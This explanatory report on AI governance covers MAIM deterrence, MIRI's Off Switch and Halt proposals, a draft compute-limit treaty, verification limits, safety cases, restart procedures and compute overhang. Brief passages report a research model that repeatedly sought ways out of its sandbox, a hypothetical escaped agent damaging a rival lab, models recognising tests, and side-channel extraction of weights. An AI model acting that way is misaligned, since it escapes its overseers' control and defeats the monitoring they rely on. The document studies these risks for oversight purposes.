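Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that the danger of escalation is a reason to manage the standoff openly, because states that fear a rival's superintelligence will consider sabotage with or without a formal doctrine. They want governments to make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, build large AI data centres away from cities, and distinguish bids for dominance from ordinary uses of AI, which rivals should leave alone. If such measures cut the risk of war from 10% to 5%, the value of sabotage in the example rises from −1.2 to 0.4, which makes the threat of sabotage believable.

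The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A believable threat is one that a government might carry out, and a 5% risk of nuclear war is terrible. The state that is about to lose also has the most reason to escalate, even if both sides have clearly described the escalation ladder.

MAIM could also make an accidental AI crisis harder to handle. If an escaped American agent damaged a Chinese AI laboratory's systems, Beijing might mistake the damage for the sabotage expected under MAIM. Washington would have to explain quickly that it had lost control of the agent, and Beijing would have to believe this even though a saboteur would give the same explanation.

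## A standing international limit on training compute

An AI emergency would leave little time to negotiate a treaty, count chips or train inspectors. Some authors therefore want states to build in advance the means to stop AI development, and a few want states to use those means before anything has gone wrong. The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence built in the near future would probably cause human extinction.

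### An Off Switch and a Halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, from a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI that might last for decades. Barnett and Scher want a Halt eventually but accept that it has too little political support today, so they mainly ask governments to build the Off Switch. A government could agree to that without sharing their view of superintelligence, because its monitoring would also help against terrorists and stolen models.

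Barnett and Scher describe three stages of a Halt. The first deals with an immediate danger, such as an escaped system. The second is a pause of months or years, which the United States might begin alone if its lead were large enough. The third is a long moratorium. Most kill-switch proposals cover only the first stage, and Barnett and Scher think this is insufficient because researchers would still need time to learn how to build advanced AI safely.

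Much of the design is still undecided. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including who should control the Off Switch, how many false alarms are tolerable, and whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow.

They compare this path with three others. In a "US National Project", Washington races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention. Under "Threat of Sabotage", deterrence of the MAIM kind keeps AI development slow. Barnett and Scher rate how much of each major risk the four paths involve:

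| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who already favour a Halt, and the top row seems to describe a Halt that works. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but a failed attempt could leave the world on one of the other three paths.

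### The proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for such a Halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. These two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general appointed by the Council. In urgent cases, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

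The agreement has to include both the United States and China because neither could pause for long alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for nuclear facilities.

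The draft sets four numerical limits. It measures clusters in "H100-equivalents", meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing speed.

| Limit | What it does | Why this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP for a training run | Bans anything larger | It is below the level at which the drafters expect danger with 2025 methods, and leaves a margin for better methods |
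| 10^23 FLOP for post-training | Bans larger amounts of further training on models that predate the agreement | Nobody can recall openly released models, but states can try to prevent major changes to them |
| 10^22 FLOP for monitoring | Requires approval for runs between this size and the ban | Models this small have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident |
| 16 H100-equivalents for a cluster | Requires larger clusters to be in registered, monitored facilities | Few individuals own so many chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a much lower limit would be hard to enforce |

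Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the EU AI Act and a hundredth of California's. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that limit. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They compare this to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

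For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause. It could also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Either inspector could refuse, however, so China could block an American hospital's training run, and vice versa.

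### Why sixteen chips

The cluster limit is meant to make a prohibited run impractically slow on unregistered hardware. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format than in this report's earlier examples and run at 50% of their top speed. They also propose deadlines for authorities to bring clusters of each size under monitoring.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
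|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Inspectors would reach each group, except the very largest sites, about when it could finish its first prohibited training run. The timetable works less well for the post-training limit, which takes a tenth as long to reach. A cluster of 100 chips could exceed that limit in 12 days, almost three months before its registration target, and even a legal, unregistered cluster of 16 chips could exceed it in 73 days. Secretly modifying an existing model would therefore be much easier than secretly training a new one.

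The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while the timetable allows two years for the smallest of these clusters. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and those below 100 to be quite difficult, so two years seems more realistic.

Consolidation would leave the chips with their current owners, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters would move into monitored buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

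Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. If they couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Subject to these checks, companies could keep selling the models they already had. Scher and colleagues justified this in 2025 by saying that existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption needs checking again before anyone signs the treaty, since OpenAI has placed a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at its highest risk level for cybersecurity.

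### Limits on research, and enforcement

A limit on training compute is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to train more capable AI with less of it. The draft would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which restricted work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general AI abilities.

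American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Tracking a few hundred people is possible, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect.

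If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The suspected country would have to admit inspectors up to 20 times a year, each time within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who could get asylum under the draft.

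Enforcement has the same weakness. The Council could demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions, but it decides by consensus, so any country on it could block measures against itself. The draft therefore also lets individual states act on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence. They would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project, seize chips or destroy a facility by military force, and would have to state publicly what would make them stop. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Between the United States and China, the treaty would therefore ultimately depend on the same threat of sabotage as MAIM, although inspections might make each side less likely to misjudge the other's intentions.

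A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. A country that openly broke the agreement could expel the inspectors and, at the speeds in the table, complete a run of 10^26 FLOP about 12 days later at a site with 100,000 chips. Destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories would lengthen the warning period to perhaps a decade, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and factories so that people could continue using existing AI.

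They acknowledge that the plan would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They believed it would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it at the time, but warned that new methods could weaken it and that a state might still run a secret project. When the proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated that the political will did not yet exist.

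They suggest working toward the treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and limited information sharing, then adding secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later setting binding limits. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 would fit the early stages, but neither government has promised to follow it with a limit on training.

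### Several hands on the switch

A more centralised design would put most frontier compute under one international organisation. The organisation would run a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there, up to a safety limit it could adjust. If it detected dangerous work, it could withdraw access to the chips and models. Member states would monitor the facilities and have their own means of stopping them, so the organisation could not use its control of AI to dominate everyone else.

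Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, owners would keep their chips and general AI capabilities would stay roughly where they are, whereas the central organisation would continue to develop more capable AI, which might persuade more governments to join. It would also monitor how people use AI, since equal access to models would not prevent states from racing to automate their industries and armies. But governments would have to trust one organisation with far more power, and an error or a theft at one of its few facilities could affect everyone.

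How well shared off-switches work depends on how many states have to agree. Suppose five states each have a switch, and each would correctly use it in 80% of emergencies and wrongly use it in 2% of quiet years. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Rule | Chance of stopping in an emergency | Chance of a false stop in a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state can stop the system | Over 99.9% | 9.6% |
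| Three of the five must agree | 94% | Under 0.01% |
| All five must agree | 33% | Almost zero |

A majority rule looks best with these invented numbers. Real governments would not decide independently, since allies share intelligence and might make the same mistake. A majority rule also gives a state no protection if it fears that three others have taken over the organisation. Letting any one state stop the system would give that protection, but a government could then shut down everyone's AI to win an unrelated dispute.

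The treaty could include shared kill switches without the central organisation. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, an arrangement in which the United States and China install kill switches in each other's large clusters. Chips could also be made to require continuing approval from several countries. Either option would let the remaining members respond quickly if a country withdrew, but would also give an attacker a way to disable a rival's computers.

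### How the ability to impose a limit erodes

Barnett argues that if governments wait for clearer evidence of danger, as they might reasonably prefer to do, a limit may become much harder or impossible to impose. He identifies 15 ways this could happen and judges whether governments could undo each one.

| What goes wrong | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| They lose track of existing chips | With difficulty |
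| They lose track of new chip production | With difficulty |
| Operators find ways around chip monitoring | Yes |
| Developers learn to train dangerous models across many small clusters | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | Almost impossible |
| New methods, or running models for longer, make training limits less relevant | Almost impossible |
| Limits on research fail | With difficulty |
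| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| The weights of such a model become public or get stolen | Almost impossible |
| An AI system that can survive and copy itself without human help gets loose | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI, or the public wants more of it | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain too much political influence | Yes |
| States refuse international inspections | Yes |
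| States lack the will to deter and punish violations | Yes |
| War, or a wider spread of power and AI development, makes agreement harder | With difficulty |

Three of the four reversible problems are political. The five he considers almost irreversible all involve knowledge or software that people, or an AI system itself, can copy. A government that refuses inspections today can accept them after an election or a frightening incident, but nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method. This is the best argument for acting early, even for someone who doubts a treaty is possible yet.

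The problems also make each other worse. Untracked chips matter more once developers can train a model across small clusters, because a smuggler no longer needs to assemble thousands of chips in one place. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips have probably been smuggled into China. If the number were 100,000 and inspectors found 99% of them, a developer could still use the remaining 1,000 to complete a banned training run in 12 days.

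States could respond to distributed training by allowing fewer chips in an unregistered cluster, or by limiting the cluster's total memory, which would make it harder to train large models there. But a lower limit would mean inspecting many more people. Meanwhile, leading AI companies continue to publish research on training across distant sites.

A limit on research can fail if researchers move to a country that refuses to cooperate. It would fail more completely if AI systems could do the research themselves, since interviewing people would then reveal little about the work.

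Political resistance to a limit grows as people come to depend on AI in their work and lives. Barnett notes that investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Voters may also resist a limit if they expect new medicines from future models or have become attached to AI companions. Allowing existing models to keep running would reduce this resistance, though it wouldn't satisfy investors who need better ones.

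He recommends some cheaper steps that governments could take now. They could keep chip production concentrated, develop better monitoring, and encourage small customers to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. These steps would keep a future limit feasible without stopping AI development, and some would be useful even if states never agreed to a limit.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

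Better algorithms deserve particular attention because they weaken a threshold even if everyone obeys it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = compute needed today / r^t

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. For the treaty's ban to stop mattering, the requirement has to fall to 10^24, a factor of 100. The time this takes is:

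t = log(100) / log(r)

The estimates Barnett cites for r range from 3 to 60. The table adds a rate between them and a much slower one.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 20 | 40 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 9-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If training the dangerous model took 10^24 FLOP, a developer could do it without breaking the ban, though inspectors would still have to approve the run. If it took 10^22 FLOP, the developer could do it in a week on 16 chips that nobody would have to register.

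The technical body could lower the thresholds to keep up, but it would also have to lower the size limit for unregistered clusters. With a threefold yearly gain, that limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half years. With a 60-fold gain, it would reach one chip in about eight months. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

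Published estimates don't settle which rate is right. Threefold is the safer figure for describing the past, because Scher and colleagues take it from a 2024 study of historical trends by Ho and others, and it is the lowest in Barnett's range. Part of the disagreement may come from which gains researchers count. If better initial training and better post-training each give a threefold gain, the combined gain is ninefold, and the ban's margin lasts only about two years.

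A steady 60-fold annual gain would be easy to notice. After two years, a model that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need less than 3 × 10^22, or about three weeks on 16 chips. Researchers could test for this directly by asking small teams to match older frontier models on a fixed budget, without copying those models' outputs. The treaty's technical body would run similar tests on models trained below the banned level of compute.

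Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After a similar invention, a regulator who adjusted the threshold once a year could be far behind within weeks. It seems reasonable for planners to treat threefold as the slow end of the range and allow for considerably faster progress.

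The calculation also shows that the treaty depends heavily on its limits on research. For a hundredfold margin to last 20 years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26% a year, which is far below even the lowest estimate of recent progress. A moratorium lasting decades would therefore need very effective research restrictions or thresholds that kept falling. Without either, a compute limit would gain a few years at most.

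### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

If someone trained a dangerous model before a limit took effect, deleting it would not reassure other countries. An inspector can watch a company erase every copy it declares, and can even destroy the disks, but neither step shows whether the company kept a copy it didn't declare.

Copying takes very little time. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte file of weights takes:

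8 × 10^12 bits / 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The copy weighs nothing, gives off no heat and leaves the original unchanged. An inspector can detect a missing chip by checking a register, but can't track copies this way because there is no fixed number of them.

Secure logs kept from the start of training could record every authorised copy of the weights, but Barnett points out that someone could still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which reconstructs secret data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer would be best placed to do this because the machines are in its own building, and it also has the strongest reason to keep a valuable model. Surveillance that began after training would miss any copy made earlier.

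Other states would therefore have to assume that the model still existed. Barnett thinks they would need at least to monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for signs that the weights were being transferred elsewhere. If the weights had spread to a limited group, the authorities might prevent further copying, but they could never be sure that they had found everyone who had them. If thousands of people had downloaded the model, the authorities could control only the computers that could run it. A few chips are enough to run the model, so many of those computers would be below the treaty's limit of 16 chips.

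Open release also creates a problem for the treaty from its first day. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. The treaty would let people keep running these models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. If better post-training methods could make one of the openly released models dangerous within that limit, states would have no way to withdraw it.

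### Whether the leverage still exists

The most direct challenge to these plans is that it is too late for them. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher at Deakin University, argues against the moderate version of the proposal, a verified slowdown of only the most capable systems. He argues that it would require each government to give up an advantage today while suspecting that its rival had not. He thinks nuclear arms control offers a good model for the rules but not for enforcing them, because inspectors can examine the centrifuges that enrich uranium, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread across the world economy.

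His main evidence is that restrictions have moved AI capability elsewhere without stopping it. Within a year after the United States tightened its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei phones. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company said that rival systems could reproduce the weakness behind the decision.

In both examples, one government acted alone. China had strong reasons to get around American controls, but would have less reason to undermine a limit that it had helped to write and that also bound the United States. The comparison with centrifuges also leaves out part of the proposal, because inspectors would check chips and data centres, which are much easier to find than algorithms. But the SMIC case still counts against the plan, because as China builds its own supply chain, other countries lose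 the ability to track chips through a few foreign suppliers, and a treaty would depend more on Chinese cooperation.

States that distrust each other can still agree to inspections. After the START I treaty on nuclear weapons took effect in 1994, the United States, Russia and other former Soviet states accepted hundreds of them within a few years. However, those inspections covered missiles and warheads that both sides already had in large numbers, so a small amount of cheating would not have changed the military balance. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent military dominance would consider even one hidden project intolerable and would want far more intrusive checks.

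Amir would concentrate on rules that he thinks countries would follow regardless of what their rivals do. He proposes requiring human authorisation for any use of lethal force and keeping a direct line between the major powers for AI crises. He sees a role for countries such as Australia in drafting rules that neither rival would accept from the other. The crisis line fits his criterion well, but countries are less certain to follow the rule on lethal force, because a commander who believes that a faster automated weapon will win may see human approval as a disadvantage. Neither measure would stop a company from training a model that it couldn't control.

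Amir is right about the present, since neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit training. But his evidence does not show that competition has permanently ruled out a limit, since governments have changed their minds about dangerous technologies after a serious accident. Barnett treats the refusal of inspections as reversible for a similar reason. He also warns, however, that nobody can know in advance when a limit will stop being workable. The accident that persuades governments could therefore involve a model they can no longer delete.

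## Lifting a restriction and restoring services

Whoever imposes a restriction, whether on a single evaluation or on frontier training worldwide, also has to decide how it will end. If there is no agreed way to lift a restriction, operators may hesitate to start one, or one meant to last a week may stay in place for years.

Operators hesitate to stop a service partly because a slow restart makes false alarms expensive. Suppose a stop costs $1 million a day and, as in the earlier example, about ten in eleven alarms are false. If the operator can restart after one day, stopping for every alarm wastes an average of about $0.9 million per alarm. If every restart needs a 60-day review, the average rises to about $55 million, and a sensible operator will ignore many warnings that would have justified a one-day stop.

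Restrictions can also outlast the danger, because officials get blamed for what happens after they lift one too early, while few people notice the harm from lifting one too late. The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about this, because its orders have no expiry date and a company that fixes its model in the fourth month would be past the 60-day deadline for going to court.

### Dates, repairs and audits

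The simplest way to end a restriction is to give it a fixed expiry date, as in the FRONTIER Act, which would make the government justify any renewal. But the restriction would then end whether or not the danger had passed, and a model with an unexplained fault could return to service. Expiry dates suit government orders to companies better than a company's hold on its own training run.

A developer can instead wait to restore access until it has repaired the fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with the research model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox. The company turned the failures into new evaluations and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour,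 and the company judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

A replay tests safeguards only against failures the company already knows about. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI also had agents attack the research environment in new ways. According to The Tribune, the company concluded that none of the routes it found to the internet was both very easy to use and invisible to its monitoring. Difficult routes may still exist, and a more capable model might find them.

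An outside audit reduces the need to trust the company's own judgement, but it can be slow. OpenAI restarted that training before METR and Redwood Research had verified its patches. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information from its reports because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

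An assessment that takes four months can't be used to decide whether to end an 11-day pause. For an audit to work as a restart condition in an emergency, the auditors would need to be in place and know the systems before the alarm.

### Making the case for a restart

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have used safety cases. The stated use matters because a good safety case for training a model in a sealed laboratory is little evidence that the company can safely sell it.

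*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This is harder than repairing a fault, because a developer that has fixed the flaw behind one incident still has to explain why other flaws won't cause another.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer might make for a system's safety. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as critically capable in cybersecurity, so it would be hard to argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe in that field. The safety case would have to rely mainly on control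 measures and evidence about how the model behaves.

Suppose a training run has three protections, each with a 10% chance of failing against a misbehaving model. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if any model that can break out of the sandbox can also disable the monitoring, those two always fail together, and the chance rises to 1%. A safety case must state such assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

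When OpenAI proposed its documentation rule for frontier training runs in September 2026, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, sets out how the review would work:

1. The training team writes a case covering alignment training (teaching the model to behave as intended), containment and monitoring.
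2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
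5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company begins a prepared procedure for pausing every affected run.

The last step means that the safety case can be used to stop a run as well as to resume one, since discovering a false assumption can halt the run before any incident. The proposal also makes the leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and includes safety in performance reviews.

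Some of the requirements are meant to keep the evidence reliable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants to store agents' records in a form nobody can alter, and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Without that tracking, a safety case could be reassuring but worthless because the model behaved well only when it recognised a test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not govern the return of a suspended commercial product. By 18 November, however, OpenAI said it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

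The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to restart. Around December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared industry standards. These would require a company to prove that its safeguards were adequate whenever its models were about to cross a capability threshold. OpenAI argues that common rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind their rivals, but it does not say who would enforce them.

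OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore improve a model substantially without the perplexity score showing that the model had reached the next threshold.

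### Ending a worldwide halt

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require evidence about the whole field of AI safety. Scher and colleagues say the details are open to debate, but suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
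- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

Governments could add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or the risk of war.

These conditions are much vaguer than the draft's limits on chips and training. The draft doesn't specify how many years of success are enough or whose agreement counts as a consensus. The first condition is also in tension with Scher and colleagues' expectation that the hardest alignment problems will appear only in very advanced systems. Researchers could build a long record of success with the models the treaty allows and still not know whether their methods would work on superintelligence. The monitored project might let them find out in small steps, but governments would need to agree on when to allow the first step.

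Scher and colleagues plan for a halt of potentially decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially, and that governments could end the halt earlier if they came to think this was safe. The halt might also end because inspections stopped working. Leaders would have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A treaty that listed only the conditions for a safe exit would give them no guidance then.

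### Bringing users back

People who depend on a suspended model need something to use in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more people adopt AI models and use them for more sensitive work. In their airborne-rabies scenario, the company announces the shutdown through every channel it has and first helps safety-critical customers switch to less capable AI systems or human operators. It then trains its defences using the leaked model that the attackers relied on, tests them, perhaps has outsiders certify them, and only then restores service.

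A fallback will usually have less capacity than the service it replaces. Suppose a model handles 1 million requests an hour, and the developer has enough spare chips to serve 200,000 with an older version. Hospitals and emergency services make 50,000 of the requests, businesses make 400,000 and the public makes 550,000. If hospitals and emergency services get everything they need, businesses can have the other 150,000, or about 38% of their usual number, and the public gets nothing. Without an order of priority, each group would get 20% of its usual number, and hospitals and emergency services would lose 80% of their service while less urgent uses continued.

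Customers should probably return to the repaired model in a different order. A hospital whose fallback works has little reason to test the repair, and a second failure could hurt its patients. The developer could begin with 1% of ordinary requests, which would be 10,000 an hour. If a remaining fault affects one request in 100,000, the developer has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in the first ten hours and a 95% chance after 30 hours. If the developer restored everything at once, the fault would affect about ten requests an hour.

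Safety research may be the most useful work for a company to restore first. When OpenAI resumed work on Astra in August, it prioritized safety and alignment research, which could provide the evidence needed to restart everything else.

Customers also need notice, but an emergency shutdown may allow only minutes, so the contract should say which fallback a customer will get and how the developer will contact it. The developer should also give notice before switching customers back, because applications adjusted to an older fallback model may fail again. A rehearsal would show both sides what a sudden loss would disrupt. For example, a hospital could go without its usual model for an hour on a quiet day, with extra staff on duty, and count the delayed tasks. If human operators would take over any of the work, the rehearsal should include them, because they may be out of practice by the time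 they are needed.

### Compute overhang

A pause can end with a larger jump in AI capability than developers would have made in a single step without it. This could happen if chips and training methods keep improving while nobody is allowed to use them for a large run. The unused potential is called a compute overhang. A common way to measure it is effective compute:

effective compute = hardware × efficiency of training methods

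Suppose that during a one-year pause the available hardware grows 2.5-fold and efficiency triples. Developers then have 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times as much effective compute as before. Capability doesn't rise in proportion to compute, but the first model trained after the pause could still be much more capable than the last one trained before it, and researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from.

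Without the pause, developers would probably have had at least as much effective compute by the same date. The objection is therefore to the size of the sudden increase when the pause ends, which depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At these rates, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have added about 6% to the effective compute available, and Anthropic's six-week delay to the initial training of new frontier models would have added about 26%. After a two-year pause, developers would have 56 times as much as when it began.

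A pause can also limit the growth of chips and research. In the table, the limits on research reduce the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 26%. At that rate, the treaty's training limit would last 20 years.

| During the pause | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on chips or research | 7.5 times | 56 times |
| No new chips | 3 times | 9 times |
| Research limits only | 3.2 times | 9.9 times |
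| No new chips, and research limits | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

Limits on research alone would not be enough for a long halt. If hardware still grew 2.5-fold each year, it would increase about 9,500-fold in a decade. Growth would probably be slower, since fewer people would buy chips they couldn't use to train frontier models. Still, a halt that allowed chip production to continue would need a very gradual exit.

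Governments could lift a pause gradually by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, with a safety case for each step. The limits would have to account for improvements in training methods. If efficiency tripled during a year-long pause, a run with the same number of FLOP as the largest one before the pause would have three times the effective compute. To allow only a doubling of effective compute, governments would have to set the first new limit at two thirds of that earlier run's FLOP.

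Safety work done during the pause may also outweigh the danger of the jump. Suppose restarting with a large jump makes a catastrophe 50% more likely than steady progress would. The pause still reduces the overall risk if the safety work cuts the danger by more than a third, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If it cuts the danger in half, the risk is 75% of what it would have been with steady progress.

How much safety work researchers can do during a pause depends partly on whether they need more capable models. One proposal is to automate alignment research with AI, which might make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues think this might work if the industry were far more cautious than it is today, but they consider relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and building stronger ones would bring back the danger the pause was meant to prevent.

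## Whether such protocols are desirable

A protocol that worked perfectly could still be a bad idea, because the power to stop a dangerous AI system is also a power to stop a useful one, a competitor or a critic. Supporters reply that a government without this power when it needs it may suffer an irreversible loss, which they consider worse than wasting money on a power it never uses and still has to guard.

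### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett argues that even governments that see no reason to restrain AI today should keep the ability to do so, at what he considers a relatively small cost. His argument relies on what economists call "option value", the value of being able to choose later. He adds that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same mechanisms as halting it, so a government can build them before deciding which it wants to do.

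Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments will need to stop AI in the next decade, and that a successful stop would prevent a loss of $10 trillion. With preparation the stop works 60% of the time, and without it 20%. The expected gain from preparing is:

0.05 × (0.6 − 0.2) × $10 trillion = $200 billion

If preparation costs $20 billion, it is well worth the money, and it would break even if the chance of needing the protocol were only 0.5%. But this calculation assumes that the protocol does no harm when it isn't being used. If having it also creates a chance of an abuse that does $10 trillion of damage, the whole expected gain disappears once that chance reaches 1.8%. People who agree about the danger from AI can therefore disagree about the protocol because some trust the government more than others do.

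### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general case for building such powers early. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

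Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have seized all glass and batteries and searched people's homes. In fact, a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

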